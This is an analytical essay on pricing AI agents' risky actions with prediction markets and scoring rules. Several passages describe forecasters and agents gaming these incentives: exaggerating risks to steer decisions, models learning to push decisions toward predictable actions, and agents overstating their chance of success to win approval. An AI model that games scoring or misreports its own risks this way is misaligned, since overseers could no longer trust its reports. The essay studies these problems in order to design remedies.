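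### Contracts on the migration

Take a contract that pays 1 if the audit on 1 July finds missing records and 0 if it doesn't. A trader buys it at a price of x in the market for migrating without a backup. If the agent does anything else, the trader gets x back. Write P(a) for the chance that the agent takes the action and P(harm | a) for the chance of harm in the cases where it does. The trader's expected profit is

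P(a) × [P(harm | a) − x]

This is zero when x equals P(harm | a), no matter how likely the action is. Two traders who disagree only about what the agent will do can therefore agree on the price.

Hanson's *Conditional Markets* builds conditional bets by splitting a dollar into two pieces, one that pays a dollar if the agent skips the backup and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A trader can swap a fraction of the first piece for a contract that pays only if the agent skips the backup and records go missing. Both sides of the swap are worthless if the agent makes the backup, so neither trader takes a risk on whether it does.

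The company also needs the size of the loss. It can make the contract pay the share of 10,000 customers whose records are missing, so that 2,500 affected customers would pay 0.25. At 20 per customer, the price multiplied by 200,000 is then the expected loss. With well-informed traders, the two markets would look like this:

| Market | Price | Charge | Agent's gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
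| Migrate without a backup | 0.001 | 200 | −100 |
| Migrate with a backup | 0.00001 | 2 | 68 |

The agent makes the backup. The company returns every bet in the first market and settles the second after the audit. If the old system were also risky, the company would need a third market on leaving the database alone, and would subtract that market's price from each of the other two prices.

### A market maker that always offers a price

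The programmer with inside knowledge may find nobody to bet against. People who know nothing about the software have no reason to accept a bet from someone who might, because one trader's gain is another's loss. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solves this with an automated market maker that a sponsor pays for. It always has a current probability, and anyone can change it. A trader who moves the probability of harm from p to p′ receives

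b × ln(p′/p) if the harm occurs

b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not

A negative amount is a payment by the trader, who must deposit enough to cover it. The sponsor chooses the number b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. Each amount is b times the trader's log score minus b times the previous trader's. In effect, each trader pays the previous trader's score, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening probability and the final one. As with an ordinary log score, a trader who cares about average winnings does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

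The same rule can be written as a price for contracts. If the market opened at 50 per cent and has since sold n₁ contracts on harm and n₀ on no harm, the price of a contract on harm is

e^(n₁/b) / (e^(n₁/b) + e^(n₀/b))

Hanson recommends opening at the sponsor's own estimate, which minimizes the expected subsidy. If that estimate is p, the sponsor expects to lose at most

b × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

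With b at 1,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, this average is about 8, but the sponsor could owe as much as 6,900 if records do go missing and traders predicted it.

Other scoring rules would also work, but Hanson shows that only the logarithmic rule prevents a conditional bet from changing the market's probability of the condition. Under that rule, a trader can bet on what happens if the agent skips a backup without changing the market's probability that the agent will skip it.

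### Correlation and cause

A charge should reflect the harm that an action causes. P(harm | a) is how often harm occurs when the agent takes the action, which can differ from the harm the action causes, just as correlation can differ from causation. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates this with a play-money market from 2022. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and prices in related markets implied 5.4 per cent if it did not. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to clashes and then escalation. But they could have set the same prices if they thought the zone itself was harmless, because declaring it would show that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks.

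Data on skipped backups can bias traders' forecasts as well as a harm model's, for example if companies skip backups mainly when the old system is already failing.

An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), gives a numerical example with seven equally likely states of the world. North Korea's leader stays in power in four of them, and in two of those four he attacks the United States whoever is president. Hillary Clinton wins the election in two of the four states where he stays in power and in one of the three where rebels overthrow him.

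| | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| In states where Clinton wins | 1/3 |
| In states where Jeb Bush wins | 1/4 |
| If someone could install either candidate | 2/7 |

Everyone in the example knows that the election doesn't affect the attack, but accurate conditional prices still make Clinton look more dangerous, because her victory is a sign that the leader is still in power.

Anders_H suggests committing in advance to choose the president by the market prices alone, so that nothing else can link the winner to the attack. Another remedy Anders_H suggests is to run separate markets for each state of the hidden cause (here, whether the leader falls) and take a weighted average of their prices. But traders may disagree about which causes matter, and the number of markets doubles with each yes-or-no cause.

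### When new information arrives before the decision

Handing the decision to the market does not always work either. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that Bolton Bailey based on one of Dynomight's puzzles. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay 1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which side coin B always lands on. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and returns the bets on the other.

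Coin A was the better choice at the start, but traders bid the price of B far above the price of A. They were right to, because the organiser would flip B only if it turned out to be the always-heads coin, and would otherwise return their money. By the close, after the announcement, prices matched the coins' true chances of landing heads.

Dynomight then described a version where the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals coin B. Before either happens, a contract on B is worth about 0.74, because half the time the reveal will come first and protect the buyer from tails. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B even though A was slightly better.

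Hanson accepts both results but replies that they depend on a particular order of events, in which traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He calls this decision selection bias, says he has discussed it since 1999, and thinks organisers can usually avoid it. They can let people with the decision-maker's information trade, and announce the decision shortly before making it. When the timing is uncertain, they can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin game, traders would then choose each day between A, B and waiting.

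In an earlier post, *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson gives an example where the error reverses a decision. Traders know only the general range of a company's value with and without its chief executive, while the board knows the exact figures. Each conditional price averages only the cases in which the board would choose that option, and the prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the traders' full information would favour dismissing. Hanson built the example as a worst case and found that most other patterns of values produced no such reversal. He also suggests measuring prices over a short, known period and paying more for information just before it. (Randomising some decisions is another remedy, with costs of its own.)

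### Can the market create its own bias?

Some critics think the problem remains even if nobody outside the market has special information. Traders know different things about general conditions, and their bets determine the decision, so the decision reveals some of what they know about those conditions.

Suppose storage hardware is sound half the time and failing half the time. A fast migration has an expected loss of 20 on sound hardware and 380 on failing hardware, and a careful migration halves both. If traders expect the market to choose the careful method in 90 per cent of the cases with failing hardware and 10 per cent of those with sound hardware, the prices imply these charges:

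Careful method = 0.9 × 190 + 0.1 × 10 = 172

Fast method = 0.1 × 380 + 0.9 × 20 = 56

The careful method looks three times as harmful, although it halves the expected loss from 200 to 100. A trader who knew this and sold contracts on the careful method at a price equivalent to 100 would lose money on average. Critics call such markets parasitic because traders profit by betting on the state of the hardware while the company bears the cost of bad decisions.

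The critics' example is hard to sustain, however. At charges of 172 and 56, an agent that gains the same from both methods would always choose the fast one, which contradicts the expectation on which the prices are based. The example works only if prices change with the state of the hardware and traders cannot predict the closing prices when they bet. If traders can see the closing prices and the agent's choice depends only on those prices, the choice gives them no further information about the hardware.

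A false belief can last more easily in a market whose bets are always refunded. If traders greatly overestimate the harm from the careful method, the agent avoids it and the company returns their money. A trader with a more accurate estimate can profit only by pushing the price down far enough to change the agent's choice, which may take more money than that trader has.

Hanson's defence holds if the agent chooses using only the closing prices and facts that traders already have, but the critics are right if the choice also reflects something that traders could not see when they bet.

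### An agent that knows more than the traders

AI agents often learn things during a job that nobody outside can see. Dynomight has an example close to this. A blogger lets people bet on whether he would reinstate a banned commenter after reading the commenter's appeal. His assistant passes on only the appeals that have at least an 80 per cent chance of success. Traders who know this price every appeal at 80 per cent or more, even the hopeless ones, because he will never read those and the bets will not count. (As a reader pointed out, this assumes that no other trader knows more than the assistant. Otherwise, someone who buys everything below 80 per cent will mostly be buying from people who know better.)

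Now suppose that 9 in 10 databases have a second copy elsewhere, so skipping the backup is harmless. For the rest, skipping it carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing 200,000. The average chance of a loss is still 1 in 1,000. The agent can check for a copy but traders cannot, and the company's rules allow it to skip the backup only if it finds one. Bets on the loss from skipping therefore count only for jobs where a copy exists, so the price falls to zero. Yet if the company ordered the agent to skip every backup, the expected loss would be 200 per job.

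While the rule is in force, a charge of zero is correct for the jobs where the agent skips the backup. But the company may see the price and drop the rule as unnecessary. A short-horizon agent that is charged nothing for skipping then has no reason to look for a copy, so it skips every backup and customers bear the 200. If traders foresee this, they raise the price to 0.001 and the agent makes every backup, which wastes 30 on each of the nine in ten jobs that didn't need one.

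By Hanson's account, the mistake is that the agent checks for a copy of the database only after trading ends. The company should have the agent check and publish the result before the market opens. For a database with a copy, the price and the charge for skipping the backup would both be 0. For one without a copy, the price would be 0.01 and the charge 2,000, so the agent would skip the backup only when that was safe. Letting the agent trade on its knowledge would be less useful, since the agent ignores winnings that arrive after its horizon.

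Publishing the check reveals only one piece of private knowledge. The critics' objection still applies if an agent notices something else in the code and doesn't report it. Wording the question around a company order does not remove the problem, because the company may give that order only when an engineer has privately confirmed that it is safe.

### Interest and small probabilities

Even if traders know exactly what an action causes, they may have no reason to correct the price of a contract on it. Suppose the contract on migrating without a backup trades at 1 per cent but is worth 0.1 per cent. A trader who sells one receives 0.01 and has to add 0.99 to cover a possible payout of 1. The expected gain is 0.009, or about 0.9 per cent of the trader's own money. At 5 per cent a year, the same money would earn about 1.7 per cent in interest over the four months the question takes to settle.

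Nobody sells, so the price stays near 1 per cent. The contract on migrating with a backup, worth 0.001 per cent, can stay at the same price, because selling it would earn only about 1 per cent. The company then charges 2,000 for either kind of migration. The agent would be left with −1,900 or −1,930, so it does nothing and gives up a job worth 68.

In general, if p is the true probability, r the yearly interest rate and T the number of years until settlement, traders have no reason to sell at any price below

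(p + rT) / (1 + rT)

For three months at 5 per cent, this limit is 1.33 per cent without a backup and 1.24 per cent with one. Any price between the true probability and the limit can persist. Subtracting the price of a third market, on leaving the database alone, would be risky because if that price were also stuck at 1 per cent, both charges would be zero and the agent would skip the backup.

The problem affects only prices that are too high. A trader who pays 0.05 per cent for a contract worth 0.1 per cent expects to double their money, so interest hardly matters. If the market maker opens at the company's own estimate, traders can therefore correct a charge that is too low far more easily than one that is too high.

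The company can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on traders' deposits. It can also let one deposit cover bets in all the markets for a job, since the agent will take only one of the actions. Hanson argues that requiring separate cash for every bet discourages small corrections, so he would let traders back new bets with existing ones that are certain to cover the loss.

Another solution is to bet on many jobs together. Suppose a contract pays 0.1 for each loss in 1,000 migrations, up to 1. Without backups, the expected number of losses is 1, so the contract is worth 0.1. Three months' interest could then hold the price as high as 0.111, which implies a charge of 222 per job instead of 200. With backups, the charge could be as high as 27 instead of 2. The agent would be left with −122 without a backup and 43 with one, so it would make the backup. But the charge would be an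 average for the whole class of jobs, like that from an expensive human panel.

### Thin trading

A subsidy guarantees that someone will take the other side of a bet, but it may not pay enough to make the bet worthwhile. With b at 1,000 and a true probability of 0.1 per cent, two traders who correct the price in opposite directions can expect the following, before interest:

| Correction | Result if no records are lost | Result if records are lost | Average gain |
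|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.1 per cent | Gains 9 | Loses 2,303 | 6.7 |
| From 0.015 to 0.1 per cent | Loses 0.85 | Gains 1,897 | 1.05 |

The first trader must deposit 2,303 for an average gain of 0.3 per cent. That is even less than the trader would gain by selling at a steady price of 1 per cent, because the price falls as the trader sells. The second trader corrects a charge of 30 that would lead the agent to skip the backup. That mistake costs society 168, but the trader expects to earn only about 1 for fixing it. Raising b to about 48,000 would increase the average gain to 50, enough to pay for some investigation. But if the market opened at 0.1 per cent, the company's expected subsidy could then reach 380 for a job that earns 100.

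The trader makes even that gain only if the company settles the bet. Once the price passes 0.016 per cent, the charge is high enough to make the agent back up the records, and the company returns the trader's money. A trader who knows the true risk therefore does better to stop buying while the price is just below that level, so that the agent still skips the backup.

### Manipulation

A manipulator can stop a migration very cheaply. With b at 1,000, raising the price of the contract on migrating with a backup from 0.001 per cent to 1 per cent costs about 10 if no loss occurs. The charge then rises from 2 to 2,000, so the agent does nothing and the manipulator gets the 10 back. Other traders would normally profit by pushing the price back down, but at 1 per cent they would earn more in interest on their money than from the trade.

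*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when one rich trader has a mistaken or biased view. The simulated traders bet on an election, each with a budget, some expertise and a tendency to stick to earlier beliefs. The rich trader moved the price temporarily, and by more when they held a larger share of the market's money or were further from the truth. The other traders corrected the price, but more slowly if they copied the market price or were slow to learn.

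A price distortion that is small in an election market could be large in a forecast charge. If a trader with a fifth of the money overestimated a risk by 1 percentage point and moved the price by a fifth of that error, the charge would rise by 400. The simulated traders also paid no interest on their stakes, so corrections would probably take longer in a market on rare harm.

Smart and colleagues suggest limits on trade sizes or budgets where organisers can enforce them. They note that much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges with strict limits, such as PredictIt's cap of $3,500 per trader. In 2024, by contrast, a French trader on the exchange Polymarket bet $45 million on Donald Trump and temporarily raised his odds. But a limit strict enough to stop someone from spending 10 to block the migration would also stop the programmer who knows that the backup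 software is faulty. Both would make the same trade, so the company should treat a sudden rise in price as a reason to investigate.

People who propose actions can also manipulate prices. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can make a plan look valuable to the holders of a digital asset without creating matching value. Its remedies need human reviewers, so it concludes that such a market cannot yet be both open to all proposals and fully automatic. A company would also need someone other than the agent's owner to decide which plans traders forecast and how those plans are described.

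### The number of markets

A job with 60 steps and two options at each step has 2⁶⁰ possible plans, about a billion billion. Hanson's market maker can in principle cover every combination of a set of variables, and its largest expected subsidy is no higher than the total for separate market makers on each variable. But in 2003 Hanson thought exact calculation became infeasible at around 30 yes-or-no variables, which have about a billion combinations.

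Alternatively, Hanson proposes storing only the most important links between variables. But if the market maker quotes approximate probabilities, traders may find patterns in its errors and repeatedly take money from the sponsor. He suggests using several overlapping market makers that each calculate their own part exactly. Traders can then profit from differences between them, but only up to the total subsidy.

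A company could instead run markets on classes of jobs. Five yes-or-no features, such as whether a second copy exists, and two ways of migrating make 64 classes. Human traders won't follow all 64, but AI systems could, at a few cents per forecast. If copies of a few models do all the trading, though, the company might as well ask those models directly and combine their answers as a panel would.

A market has a clearer advantage when someone the company doesn't know has the evidence. The programmer needs only one market, on whether the backup software will fail to restore some records in the next four months. The company can subsidise that market heavily, because thousands of migrations depend on the answer, and give the market price to the harm model or panel that sets the charge for each job.

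## Keeping forecasters honest when their forecasts change the decision

Charging an agent for forecast harm can prevent the event that would have tested the forecast. If a forecaster overstates the risk of migrating without a backup, the agent makes the backup, and nobody learns what would have happened without it. A scoring rule based on outcomes can penalize a forecast only if the agent takes the action in question. Forecasters can therefore earn more either by making accurate forecasts or by steering the agent toward actions whose results are easy to predict.

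### How exaggeration pays

Suppose an agent has to update the database software and can use either of two methods that benefit it equally. A gradual update has a 30 per cent chance of causing an outage, which would cost customers 400. An instant update has a 1 per cent chance of damaging records, which would cost them 20,000. The exact charges are 120 for the gradual update and 200 for the instant one, so the agent should update gradually.

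The company pays its forecaster a fixed fee minus 100 times the Brier score for the method the agent uses. If the forecaster honestly reports a 30 per cent chance of an outage from the gradual update, the agent chooses that method, and the forecaster expects a deduction of 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 because outages are hard to predict. If the forecaster instead reports 60 per cent, the charge for the gradual update rises to 240 and the agent chooses the instant update. The forecaster's honest forecast for the instant update is 1 per cent, which has an expected deduction of only 0.99. The lie therefore earns the forecaster about 20 and costs customers 80 on average, and the false forecast is never tested because the gradual update doesn't take place.

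An honest forecast has the lowest expected Brier score when harm is almost impossible or almost certain, regardless of how large the harm is. A forecaster paid for low scores therefore prefers actions with a small chance of disaster to actions that often cause minor harm, which is the opposite of what a company worried about catastrophes wants.

Changing the scoring rule does not easily solve this problem. In 2010, Othman and Sandholm considered a decision-maker who always takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success, and proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives an expert the right incentives in that case. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't reward the expert more for a good result than for a bad one. Othman and Sandholm constructed a rule that works for a single expert, but found that when several traders inform the decision through an automated market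 maker, a trader can always benefit from exaggerating.

For example, suppose the price for the gradual update is correct, but the price for the instant update is 3 per cent, implying a charge of 600, when it should be 1 per cent. A trader who corrects it earns nothing, because the agent still updates gradually and the company returns the bet. If the trader instead pushes the price down to 0.5 per cent, the charge falls to 100, the agent chooses the instant update and the bet counts. The trader expects a profit because 0.5 per cent is closer to the correct price than 3 per cent was. This trader understates the harm, whereas the forecaster in the first example overstated it.

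### Taking every action some of the time

Chen, Kash, Ruberry and Shnayder proposed the standard remedy in 2011. The decision-maker takes every action with some probability above zero, and divides the score for the action it takes by that action's probability. Let φⱼ be the probability of action j and sⱼ the expected score of the forecast for it. The forecaster's expected total is then

Σ φⱼ × (sⱼ / φⱼ) = Σ sⱼ

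The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing them. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) write in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the expected payoff is the same as from a separate, properly scored forecast of each action.

To apply this to a forecast charge, the company has to overrule the agent occasionally. Suppose it picks 5 per cent of jobs at random and makes the agent use the method with the higher charge. The table gives the forecaster's expected deduction under three policies.

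| Policy | Honest forecast | Claims a 60 per cent chance of an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the method with the lower charge | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Use the other method in 5 per cent of jobs | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| The same, with each deduction divided by the method's probability | 22.0 | 31.0 |

Random orders alone barely help, because the lie is so rarely tested. Dividing by the probability makes each test count 20 times as much, and the lie then costs the forecaster 9. (Random orders also remove the gap between conditional and causal forecasts.)

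Forecasters don't need to know the probabilities, but they must trust that the company will carry out its random orders. If engineers quietly cancel half of these orders and use the other method, the honest forecaster still loses 22 but the liar loses only 16. Hudson (2024) doubts in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, and notes that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

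### What the random orders cost

For the software update, random orders cost customers 4 per job, which is 5 per cent of the difference in expected harm (80). In the original migration, ordering the agent to skip the backup in 1 per cent of jobs would cost about 1.70 per job, which many companies would pay for honest forecasts.

If the migration puts one billion at risk instead of 200,000, the same policy costs about 10,000 per job. The company could cut this to about 1 by skipping the backup in only one job in a million, but it would have to multiply the forecaster's deduction by a million. A forecaster who had correctly put the risk at 1 in 1,000 would owe almost 100 million if the records were lost.

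Few forecasters could pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns. A forecaster with 1 million to lose would do best to state a risk of zero. Losing the records would ruin them whether they had said zero or 1 in 1,000, and saying zero avoids any deduction if the records survive. The remedy therefore fails for the harms where a charge is most needed, unless someone else takes on the risk.

Wang and Pfeiffer's version with securities moves that risk to the company. Traders buy contracts that pay 1/φ if the company takes the named action and the named outcome follows, and nothing otherwise. If φ is 5 per cent, a contract on damage from the instant update pays 20. Its expected value is 0.05 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.01, which equals the probability of damage, so the company can read the price as a forecast. A trader can't lose more than the purchase price, but the company doesn't refund contracts on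 actions it did not take.

At a probability of one in a million, each winning contract would pay a million. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes the company's financial risk to a third party, but customers would still lose the records that the random order destroys.

Developers can also use such scores to train software. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) did this in simulations with agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. A developer can take harmful actions freely in a simulator, but it is unclear whether a company could do the same for real decisions.

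### Trials on harmless copies

The company could run both updates on copies of the database filled with invented customers, and score forecasters on the results. Because it tests both updates regardless of the forecasts, forecasters can't avoid a test by changing the agent's choice. An ordinary proper scoring rule is then enough, and the agent can always take the action with the best value after charges. If copies are expensive, the company can test a random tenth of its jobs. The selection doesn't depend on the forecasts, so the company doesn't need to divide scores by the probability of being tested.

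The drawback is that honest forecasters now predict what will happen to the copy. If copies never have a hardware fault that causes half of all real losses, the forecast for skipping the backup falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the charge falls from 200 to 100. More trials on copies would not reveal the mistake. Copies also cannot reproduce how customers react to a misleading message, and a loss that takes three months to appear in reality may take just as long to appear in the copy.

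*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) is the nearest formal treatment. Forecasters predict a proxy, which the decision-maker can check and which is statistically related to how good the actions are. In the simplest version, the proxy is the decision-maker's own private evidence, such as an inspection report that forecasters haven't seen. In the second version, it comes from an adviser who receives a share of the decision-maker's results, and in the third, from two people paid by peer prediction. All three versions assume that everyone's evidence is independent given the truth, and the last two also require that the adviser or the two peers not collude with the forecasters.

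In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations of the first version, each piece of evidence about an action was right two-thirds of the time. The agents learned to decide about as well as a calculation that used everyone's evidence.

Rare harm makes a noisy proxy much less useful. Suppose an inspection flags 80 per cent of the migration scripts that would lose records and 20 per cent of the safe ones. If the probability of a loss is p, the probability of a flag is

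f = 0.2 + 0.6p

so a 1 in 1,000 risk of loss means a 20.06 per cent chance of a flag. The company can work backward from f to p, but an error of one percentage point in f changes the charge by about 3,300. A trial on a close copy is a better proxy because safe scripts rarely fail it. For actions whose harm is mostly technical, it can replace most random orders. The company would still need some real outcomes, perhaps from random orders on low-stakes jobs, to find out how closely the copies match reality.

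### Paying for good results

In Hudson's summary, Oesterheld and Conitzer instead let the expert choose the action and pay them in proportion to the result. A forecaster who bears 1 per cent of customers' losses expects to lose 1.20 from the gradual update and 2.00 from the instant one, and so has no reason to steer the agent to the worse method. Hudson objects that the decision-maker has to put a value on every outcome, which is often difficult. That matters less here, because a company has to value the harm anyway to set a charge.

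But paying the forecaster a share of the results rewards only the right choice. A forecaster who multiplied both risks by the same factor would lead the agent to the same method and earn the same amount, though the charges would be wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that adding a small accuracy bonus fixes this for the action taken. The bonus must be too small to give the forecaster a reason to steer the agent to a worse action. In the update example, the forecaster's share differs by 0.80 between the methods, so the bonus must stay below 0.80. To set this limit, the company needs a minimum for the gap between the actions before it asks anyone about their risks.

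Boeken and colleagues also prove a more general impossibility result. If forecasters give a separate forecast for each action, the correct answers no longer depend on what they say. But ordinary scoring rules can still reward wrong answers if the forecasts affect which action is taken. In their example, a forecaster predicts a terrible traffic jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to a more predictable road, where the forecaster scores well.

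Their second remedy removes the reward for predictability, which comes from the q(1 − q) term in the expected Brier score, where q is the true probability. If the company uses a method n times under the same forecast p and harm follows in a share q̂ of them, it can charge the forecaster

(q̂ − p)² − q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1)

This equals (p − q)² on average, even for n = 2. An honest forecaster therefore expects a deduction of zero from either update. Overstating the risk of an outage no longer earns 20, but it isn't penalized either, because the agent never uses the gradual method and so never tests the claim. The remedy removes the incentive to lie but gives forecasters no reason to investigate the rejected action.

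### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson removes the same incentive by scoring each forecaster against the others. With two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the other's. If one steers the agent to a more predictable action, both scores improve equally, so the difference stays the same.

Suppose both forecasters know the true risks of the update. One claims that updating gradually has a 60 per cent chance of causing an outage, and the other truthfully says 30 per cent. The company uses the most favourable forecast for each action, so the agent updates gradually. The liar's expected Brier score is 0.30 and the honest forecaster's is 0.21, so the liar pays the honest forecaster an expected 0.09. If both say 60 per cent, the agent chooses the instant update and neither gains, but either could earn an expected 0.09 by telling the truth instead.

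Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the company takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The company can also get honest forecasts for other actions by randomising only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so it never has to risk a catastrophe.

The proofs assume that all forecasters know the same true probabilities, and using the most favourable forecast is dangerous when they don't. The panel of five described earlier gave risks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. With the lowest of these, the charge for skipping the backup is 20, so the agent skips it. With exactly two forecasters, the company can use their average instead, provided its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. Simply comparing expected losses satisfies it.

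The experimental evidence comes from a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on their own accuracy learned to push the decision toward predictable actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. The results kept improving when models were trained to compete against a copy of themselves, because these models did not learn to manipulate the decision. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it, most quickly when the two copies made slightly different predictions. No one has tested whether competition works as well with large models and real harm.

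| Method | What it elicits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders, with scores divided by probability | The risk of every action | Taking every action at known odds, and forecasters who can pay |
| Securities with random orders | The risk of every action | Taking every action at known odds, and a company that can pay |
| Proxy forecasts | The chance of a result on the proxy | A known link between proxy and harm, independent evidence and no collusion |
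| Share of results | The best action | A value for every outcome |
| Share of results plus a small accuracy bonus | The best action and its risk | A value for every outcome, and a minimum gap between actions |
| Brier score without the reward for predictability | The risk of the action taken | Repeated outcomes under one forecast |
| Zero-sum scoring | The best action and its risk | At least two forecasters with the same information |

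A company that can build close copies should probably start with them, because it can then test rejected actions without harming anyone. Zero-sum scoring is the better choice when no copy is possible and the company can run two AI forecasters on the same evidence.

### Forecasters who care which action the agent takes

The forecasters discussed so far care only about their pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he or she has a reason to predict rain.

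Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever it gains from the decision. Suppose a backup vendor forecasts the risks of a migration and earns 20 whenever the agent makes a backup. The company deducts 20 from the vendor's score each time, which cancels the income from the sale and leaves an ordinary proper score. Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form. The company doesn't have to reveal how it decides, as long as it promises to deduct the vendor's gain from whatever decision it makes.

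The vendor may prefer not to take part. If it expects the agent to make a backup anyway, it can keep its 20 by staying silent. To be sure that the vendor takes part, the company has to offer it at least as much in total for an honest forecast as it could get from its favourite decision. Choosing forecasters who have little at stake, or who share the company's interests, is cheaper.

The company also has to know the size of the stake. If it knows only that the stake is within a range of width δ, the vendor can gain at most 2δ by lying, which is 20 for a range of 15 to 25. If the company always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, that limit falls to 10.

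Limiting how much a vendor can gain from misstating a probability also limits how far it can profitably misstate it. Under a Brier score multiplied by β, misstating a probability by d costs the vendor βd². If β is 100,000, a vendor that stands to gain 10 could profit from any misstatement of less than one percentage point, which is enough to change the charge by almost 2,000. Keeping the error in the charge below 20 would require a β of one billion. Even a small unknown stake in the decision can therefore distort a forecast of rare harm.

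Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, as the weather does. A migration without a backup has an outcome only if someone runs it, so the company would have to combine the deduction with copies, random orders or another method above.

### An agent that forecasts its own harm

The agent often has the most information about what it will do, so the company may want to ask it for the forecast. But if that forecast sets the agent's charge, the agent saves 200 by reporting that skipping the backup is perfectly safe.

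*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement, in which an agent's report determines whether it may act. The agent knows the probability p that its action will succeed and reports r. It receives β times a proper score for accuracy, plus a prize worth γ if the company approves the action. The company wants to approve only when p is above a break-even probability. If a success is worth 10, a failure costs 90 and sending the job to a person is worth 0, the break-even probability is 0.90.

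A company that approves every report of 0.90 or more will approve too many actions, because agents just below the bar will exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no approval rule can both separate good actions from bad ones and keep all reports honest. Their solution is to let the agents exaggerate and raise the bar to allow for it. Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of p costs the agent β(r − p)². The right bar is the report at which this cost equals the prize for an agent exactly at break-even:

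bar = break-even probability + √(γ/β)

When γ/β is 0.0064, the threshold is 0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98. The table gives the penalty for exaggerating in units of β, so an agent will accept a penalty of up to 0.0064.

| True probability of success | Cost of reporting 0.98 | Best report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.0100 | 0.88 | Refused |
| 0.89 | 0.0081 | 0.89 | Refused |
| 0.91 | 0.0049 | 0.98 | Approved |
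| 0.95 | 0.0009 | 0.98 | Approved |
| 0.99 | Not needed | 0.99 | Approved |

With the bar at 0.98, the company makes the same decisions as if it could read the agents' beliefs. With the bar at 0.90, it would have approved every agent that believed the probability was above 0.82. The right bar depends on γ/β, which the company has to estimate from how the agent was trained, but not on how common good and bad actions are. If the true ratio is 0.01, a company using a bar of 0.98 approves agents with beliefs from 0.88 upward. If the ratio is 0.0025, it rejects agents with beliefs between 0.90 and 0.93.

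The bar can be gradual rather than a sharp cut-off. In this example, the chance of approval could rise linearly from 0 at a report of 0.94 to 1 at a report of 0.98, and the company would still make the right decisions. A gentler slope would cause some mistakes.

The method works only if the bar is no higher than 1, so γ/β can be at most (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01. Above that ratio, some bad agents would gain approval by reporting certainty and come out ahead despite the penalty. The company can then approve only agents that report certainty, and approve them only some of the time. At a ratio of 0.02, it would approve half of them. Agents below 0.90 would again gain nothing by exaggerating, but the company would lose half of the good actions.

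Rare harm leaves much less room between the break-even probability of success and certainty. Skipping the backup saves 30 and puts 200,000 at risk, so the break-even probability is 0.99985. If the prize is the 30 saved, β would have to be at least 1.3 billion. The log score does better because its penalty for exaggeration has no upper limit. With β at about 143,000, the bar would be a stated risk of 1.5 in 100,000. But an agent that stated that risk and then lost the records would face a penalty of about 1.6 million, eight times the loss itself.

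If the company raises the bar, it also can't use the reports to set a forecast charge. Every agent with a true probability of success between 0.90 and 0.98 reports 0.98. If a failure costs 1,000, each of these agents is charged 20, though its true expected harm could be anywhere from 20 to 100. The company can't correct the figure because all these agents report the same one. Lovén and Tarkoma say that exaggeration is harmless when the report only decides approval, but not when it is also used to calculate a premium or a capital charge.

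Their model leaves out a difficulty with short-horizon agents. If the accuracy score arrives three months after the job, a short-horizon agent gives it no weight, so β is effectively zero and every such agent reports certain success. The company can ask such an agent for a forecast only if the forecast can be scored before the job ends, for instance by a quick trial on a copy. Even then, the company should use that forecast only to decide whether the agent may proceed, and should get the forecast that sets the charge from somebody else.

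## Checking forecasts of rare and extreme harm

Honest forecasters can still be wrong, and when harm is rare, it is hard to tell from their past results how wrong they are. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of harm from migrating a database without a backup at 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. The charge is then 20 instead of 200, which is too low to make the agent back up the records, but the error barely changes the usual measures of accuracy.

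### Scores that hardly change

Compared with the correct forecast, the expected Brier score rises by

(0.001 − 0.0001)² = 0.00000081

and the expected log score by

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014

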